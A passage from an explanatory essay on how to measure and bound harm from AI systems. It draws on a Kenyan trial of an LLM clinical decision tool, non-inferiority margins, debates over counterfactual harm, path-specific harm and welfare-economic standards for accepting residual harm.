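- That the tool is safe for patients outside the trial. The trial excluded emergencies, but also people who came for vaccinations, weight checks or routine antenatal care.
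- That it is safe in other clinics. Penda regularly audits its clinicians' work, and a clinic that doesn't might catch fewer of the AI's mistakes, though Agweyu and colleagues think it might also benefit more.
- That a version built on a newer model is equally safe.
- That clinicians lose nothing. Agweyu and colleagues warn that relying on the tool could erode their skills.

The share *e* depends heavily on what counts as harm. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports a review of 1,469 records from 16 Kenyan clinics that used such a tool in 2024. Physicians found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of them (7.8%), and 67 of these recommendations (4.6% of records) ended up in the clinician's final notes. In 118 records, the clinician fully removed a risk that had been in the original notes. A developer could truthfully report a harm rate of several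 percent if *H* means dangerous advice, or of less than 0.1% if it means a hospitalization that reviewers blame on the tool.

### Fixing the allowed harm in advance

Reviewers can't always tell whether the AI caused a particular hospitalization, but a randomized trial can show whether hospitalizations are more common with it. A non-inferiority test uses this comparison to limit the harm. Before the trial, researchers fix a margin *δ*, the largest increase in the rate of harm that they are willing to accept. Afterwards they calculate a confidence interval for

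(rate of harm with the AI) − (rate of harm without it),

and they call the AI non-inferior only if the whole interval lies below *δ*. In an ordinary test, researchers presume that there is no difference, so a small trial usually ends with no evidence of harm. In a non-inferiority test they presume that the AI is unacceptably harmful, so a small trial usually fails.

Agweyu and colleagues acknowledge that they set no such margin. The results for hospitalization or death illustrate what a margin would have meant. In the control group, 3.7 of every 1,000 patients were hospitalized or died. The upper end of the interval for the adjusted odds ratio was 1.94, which corresponds to about 3.4 additional cases per 1,000.

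| Margin: additional hospitalizations or deaths | People per million patients | Patients needed in each group | Does the Kenyan result meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per 1,000 | 5,000 | 2,300 | Yes |
| 1 per 1,000 | 1,000 | 57,000 | No |
| 1 per 10,000 | 100 | 5.7 million | No |

The sample sizes give an 80% chance of passing if the AI makes no difference and patients are independent. Under the trial's assumption about shared clinicians, the samples would have to be 50% larger for the same chance.

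The table also shows why researchers have to choose the margin before they see the results. Otherwise, they could pick 5 per 1,000 and announce that the tool had passed, although a margin that size would allow the rate of hospitalization or death to more than double.

Passing the test limits only the net increase. If the tool put 2,500 people per million in the hospital and kept 2,000 others out, the net increase would be 500 per million, which is within a margin of 1 per 1,000. Small increases can also add up over repeated tests. If a developer tests each update against the previous version with that margin, ten updates could together add up to 10 hospitalizations or deaths per 1,000 patients. Testing every update against the original baseline is safer.

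### Whether harm to individuals should guide decisions

Doctors regularly use treatments that have passed such tests. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023) point out in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine* that a doctor who prescribes one is exercising due care, even though it may kill some patients who would have survived without it. Sarvet and Stensrud therefore distinguish two meanings of harm. Counterfactual harm occurs when a person does worse with a treatment than they would have without it. Interventionist harm occurs when a patient gets a treatment with a worse expected result than the alternative, given what is known about that patient. Experiments can measure expected results, but they can usually only put bounds on counterfactual harm.

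Mueller and Pearl (2022), in *Personalized Decision Making*, argue that decisions should take counterfactual harm into account. They imagine a drug for a deadly disease that works equally well in trials on women and on men. They also imagine a survey of how patients fare when they can choose whether to take the drug, and 70% of each sex choose it.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Survive in the trial with the drug | 49% | 49% |
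| Survive in the trial without it | 21% | 21% |
| Survive among those who choose it | 27% | 70% |
| Survive among those who avoid it | 70% | 70% |
| Saved by the drug | 28% | 49% |
| Killed by the drug | 0% | 21% |

The last two rows come from combining the trial with the survey, as in the case of the users who could choose the AI. Men who choose the drug and survive make up 49% of all men, the same share that would survive if all men took it. The drug would therefore kill the men who avoid it and survive, who are 21% of all men. By the same reasoning, the men who choose the drug and survive would all die without it, so it saves 49% of all men.

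Mueller and Pearl conclude that a woman should take the drug without hesitation, but a man has a serious decision to make. They add that researchers now have a reason to look for a marker that identifies the men at risk. If doctors could withhold the drug from exactly those men, 70% of men would survive instead of 49%.

### The objection that more people will die

Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call this approach "dangerously misguided". They consider a doctor who knows the figures for men but not what the patient would have chosen. If the doctor weights a death caused by the drug three times as heavily as a life saved by it, the harm counts for 3 × 21 = 63 and the benefit for 49, so the doctor withholds the drug. Withholding it from all men would reduce their survival from 49% to 21%. Sarvet and Stensrud make the more general point that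 more people will usually die when policymakers give special weight to counterfactual harm.

Such a policy is also hard to apply, because the decision depends on a number that experiments don't reveal. If *b* is the fraction helped, *h* the fraction harmed and *λ* the weight on harm, the doctor compares *b* with *λh*. Since *b* − *h* is the average effect, *m*₁ − *m*₀,

*b* − *λh* = (*m*₁ − *m*₀) − (*λ* − 1)*h*.

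With equal weights, *λ* is 1 and *h* drops out, so the doctor needs only the average effect. If harm gets more weight than benefit, *h* matters again. In the example, the trial alone shows only that between 0 and 21% of men are harmed. A doctor who gives harm three times the weight of benefit should give the drug if the fraction is below 14% and withhold it if it is above, but no trial, however large, could show whether it is above or below. Sarvet and Stensrud note that there are several rules for deciding when *h* is known only within a range, and that these rules can give different answers even with unlimited data. No one could check afterwards whether a decision had been right for a particular patient, either.

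*Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (Sarvet and Stensrud, 2024) shows that the men's case does not need counterfactual reasoning. Combining the trial with the survey gives the average effect separately for men who would choose the drug and men who would not. Among men who would choose it, survival is 70% with the drug and zero without it, and among the others these rates are reversed. So the marker that Mueller and Pearl hoped for is the patient's own preference, which a doctor can learn by asking. Sarvet and Stensrud prove that with such data, the two approaches always agree on whether a treatment harms anyone, but they do not prove that the approaches lead to the same decision when a doctor gives harm extra weight.

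In *Russian roulette* (2024), Gelman and Mikhaeil test the idea of giving harm extra weight on a simpler choice. A player must fire a six-chamber or a seven-chamber revolver, each loaded with one bullet. The chance of survival is 5/6 with six chambers and 6/7 with seven, so the seven-chamber gun is the obvious choice. But suppose the six-chamber gun is the standard option and the spins are independent. Switching to the seven-chamber gun then saves the player with probability 6/42 and kills a player who would have survived with probability 5/42. Someone who gives harm twice the weight of benefit compares 6/42 with 10/42 and keeps the more dangerous gun. Gelman and Mikhaeil suggest treating the spin as part of the option, so that the player compares the chances of survival instead of two fixed results.

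Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, reply with a courtroom example that uses the same numbers. A judge must either release an arrested person before trial or impose cash bail. Suppose that 83% of those released would commit no new crime, compared with 86% of those on bail. If the outcomes are independent, bail prevents a new arrest for 14% of people and causes one for 12%. A judge who thinks the state should be especially reluctant to cause harm by coercion could sensibly prefer release. Koch and colleagues prove that such preferences satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice, provided they concern what would happen under both options and not just the result that occurs. This answers the charge of incoherence, but it doesn't establish how many people bail harms.

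For decisions about a drug or an AI tool that patients accept voluntarily, Dawid and Senn seem to have the better argument, since giving extra weight to harm leads to more deaths and nobody can measure whether it achieved its purpose. But their argument doesn't support a no-harm claim, because a doctor could be right to give the drug to every man whose preference is unknown even though it harms some people.

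### Three treatments in a circle

*Counterfactual Harm*, the counter-argument from December 2025, raises a different problem, which appears with more than two options. It uses invented trial results for latent tuberculosis, with six possible outcomes ranked from 1 (death) to 6 (cure without side effects).

| Treatment | Outcomes, with their rank |
|---|---|
| None | 1/6 die (1), 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis (4) |
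| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensively resistant tuberculosis (2), 1/2 recover with side effects (5) |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop less resistant tuberculosis (3), 1/6 recover without side effects (6) |

Strong antibiotics leave 50% to 67% of patients better off than no treatment and the rest worse off. Weak antibiotics leave 50% to 67% of patients better off than strong ones and the rest worse off. A doctor who always picks the treatment that helps more people than it harms would therefore switch from no treatment to strong antibiotics, and then to weak ones. But weak antibiotics leave 67% to 83% of patients worse off than no treatment.

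The circle arises because counting people treats every loss alike. Going from a cure to resistant tuberculosis counts the same as going from latent to resistant disease. Comparing expected scores avoids the circle, but the ranking then depends on the scores chosen. *Counterfactual Harm* gives two plausible-looking sets of scores that rank the three treatments in opposite orders. Koch and colleagues attribute the circle to comparing treatments in pairs, and show that preferences over people's outcomes under all the options together have no such circles.

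Software updates could produce the same cycle. Each version might help more users than it harms compared with the one before, while the third leaves most users worse off than the first. A bounded claim therefore has to specify a particular version as its baseline *B*.

### Separating harm by its route

A bounded claim can also be limited to harm that happens in a particular way. In their September 2026 work on path-specific harm, Yan and colleagues give exact definitions of direct harm and of harm through an intermediate step *M*, such as how long a clinician examines the patient. Let *Y*(*z*, *m*) be a person's outcome with treatment *z* and intermediate step *m*, and let *M*(1) and *M*(0) be that step with and without the treatment. A person suffers

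direct harm if *Y*(1, *M*(0)) < *Y*(0, *M*(0)),

indirect harm if *Y*(1, *M*(1)) < *Y*(1, *M*(0)).

These harms can cancel out. Suppose a tool gives misleading advice about half of all patients, but also makes clinicians examine them for longer and notice the mistake. The advice alone would cure the other half, but longer examinations delay their treatment until it no longer works. Nobody ends up worse off than without the tool, yet its advice harms the first half and the longer examinations harm the second. The developer could help the second group by making the tool faster, but this might expose the first group to its bad advice.

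Yan and colleagues applied the method to Moving to Opportunity, an American experiment that randomly offered housing vouchers so that poor families could move to less poor neighborhoods. The vouchers improved adults' mental health on average, but Yan and colleagues estimate that the vouchers worsened it for between 31% and 52% of adults. They also estimate that at least 27% were harmed through something other than the change in neighborhood poverty. Their estimate of the share harmed through neighborhood poverty ranges from 0 to 97%, which is too wide to be very informative.

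The 27% bound depends on the estimation method, and a simpler method gives about 12%. The analysis also assumes that, after adjusting for recorded characteristics, nothing else affects both where people live and their mental health. This could be false even though a lottery assigned the vouchers, because the lottery did not determine where families lived afterwards. The analysis counts any worsening of the score, however small, as harm.

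A developer risks claiming too much from evidence about one way an AI could cause harm. Evidence that a chatbot's advice harms almost nobody would not support the claim that the chatbot as a whole harms almost nobody, because it might also harm people by replacing conversations with friends.

### Prospects, totals and compensation

A bounded claim does not establish whether the remaining harm is acceptable. Welfare economics offers several standards that a system can meet even if it harms someone. Each standard requires different evidence when applied to Ana, Ben, Carla, David and Esther.

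| Standard | Does the AI system meet it? | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's prospects improve beforehand | Depends on what people know and how they feel about risk | Outcomes with and without the AI, for every group that people can distinguish in advance |
| Total gains exceed total losses | Yes, $12,500 against $6,000 | The average effect on everyone affected, including non-users |
| The losers receive compensation | Only if someone pays Esther $6,000 | Who lost, and how much |

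The standard for prospects is close to avoiding interventionist harm, so a randomized experiment can test it without revealing anyone's individual effect, but an average isn't enough. Suppose none of the five people knows which position they will be in. With the AI, their average income rises from $5,300 to $6,600, but each has a one-in-five chance of being left with $1,000. For someone who cares equally about every percentage change in income, the gamble without the AI is worth as much as a guaranteed $5,194, and the gamble with it $5,274. That is a gain of less than 2%, compared with about 25% in average income, and a slightly more cautious person would prefer to go without the AI. If Esther knows beforehand that her occupation is the exposed one, her prospects get worse and the system fails the standard.

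Comparing total gains with total losses requires the least evidence, because the average effect multiplied by the number of people gives the net total. But it is hard to include everyone affected. In the town with 80 jobs, a trial that followed only users would have shown a benefit where there was none. The comparison also requires a common unit, so someone has to decide how many hours of saved work make up for a missed cancer.

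Compensation is the most demanding standard because an average doesn't show who lost or how much. Paying by group would leave Esther with nothing, since the countryside gained on average. Sharing everything equally would give each person $6,600, which is $400 less than Esther earned before, even though the total gains are more than twice her loss. A universal income can therefore leave losers uncompensated even in a society that has become much richer.

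When harm always ends in a visible outcome, a fund could compensate everyone harmed who reports that outcome, without knowing which cases the AI caused. If a medical tool can harm patients only by causing a complication, for example, the fund could pay every patient who reports one, though many of them wouldn't have been harmed by the tool. This doesn't work for incomes, because a person's pay may have risen by less than it would have without the AI. A fund also can't compensate a graduate for losing out on a job if neither the fund nor the graduate knows it happened, and no payment can compensate a person for their own death.

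### The cost of withholding a system

A strict no-harm standard would have ruled out replacing the second radiologist with the AI in the Stockholm breast-screening study. Refusing the change protects the 8 women whose cancers would be missed after it, but leaves 19 others with undetected cancers. If the hospital had already made the change, the same standard would forbid reversing it, because the 19 would then be worse off. The standard therefore favors whichever arrangement is already in place. Sarvet and Stensrud make a related point about the maxim "first, do no harm": giving extra weight to harm from treatment ignores that withholding treatment is also a decision, and that either choice can lead to a death.

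The reply is that a benefit to one person doesn't cancel a loss to another. John Rawls objected in 1971 that adding up gains and losses across a society treats many people as if they were one. In an example from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, a technician is trapped under equipment in a television station and getting painful electric shocks. Rescuing him means interrupting a World Cup match for 15 minutes. Scanlon thinks the station should rescue him however many people are watching, because no viewer loses anything comparable to what he suffers.

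This is a strong argument against an AI system that saves millions of people a few minutes each and ruins one person. It is much weaker in the breast-screening case, where missing a cancer is equally serious with or without AI, and more women gain than lose. It also matters whether people accepted the risk, as the patients in Kenya did when they consented to a trial and Esther did not.

A compromise is to require that a system improve people's prospects and to cap serious harm. Similarly, Yan and colleagues suggest choosing the policy with the largest average benefit among those that keep harm within an acceptable limit. To be sure that a system stays within the cap, a developer has to compare the cap with the upper bound on the fraction of people harmed. For common outcomes, that bound is usually too high to be useful. It was 40% for the AI tutor that raised the pass rate.

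Caps are more practical for rare, severe outcomes, because a system cannot have caused more of them than occurred. Even if the Kenyan tool caused every hospitalization and death in the AI group, the upper bound on the rate would be about 1 in 210, treating patients as independent. The trial could show that the tool stays below a cap of 1 in 200 for these outcomes within 14 days, without anyone judging what caused them. For a cap of 1 in 10,000, the researchers would have to rely on the reviewers' judgment and observe about 30,000 patients without any case that the reviewers blamed on the tool.
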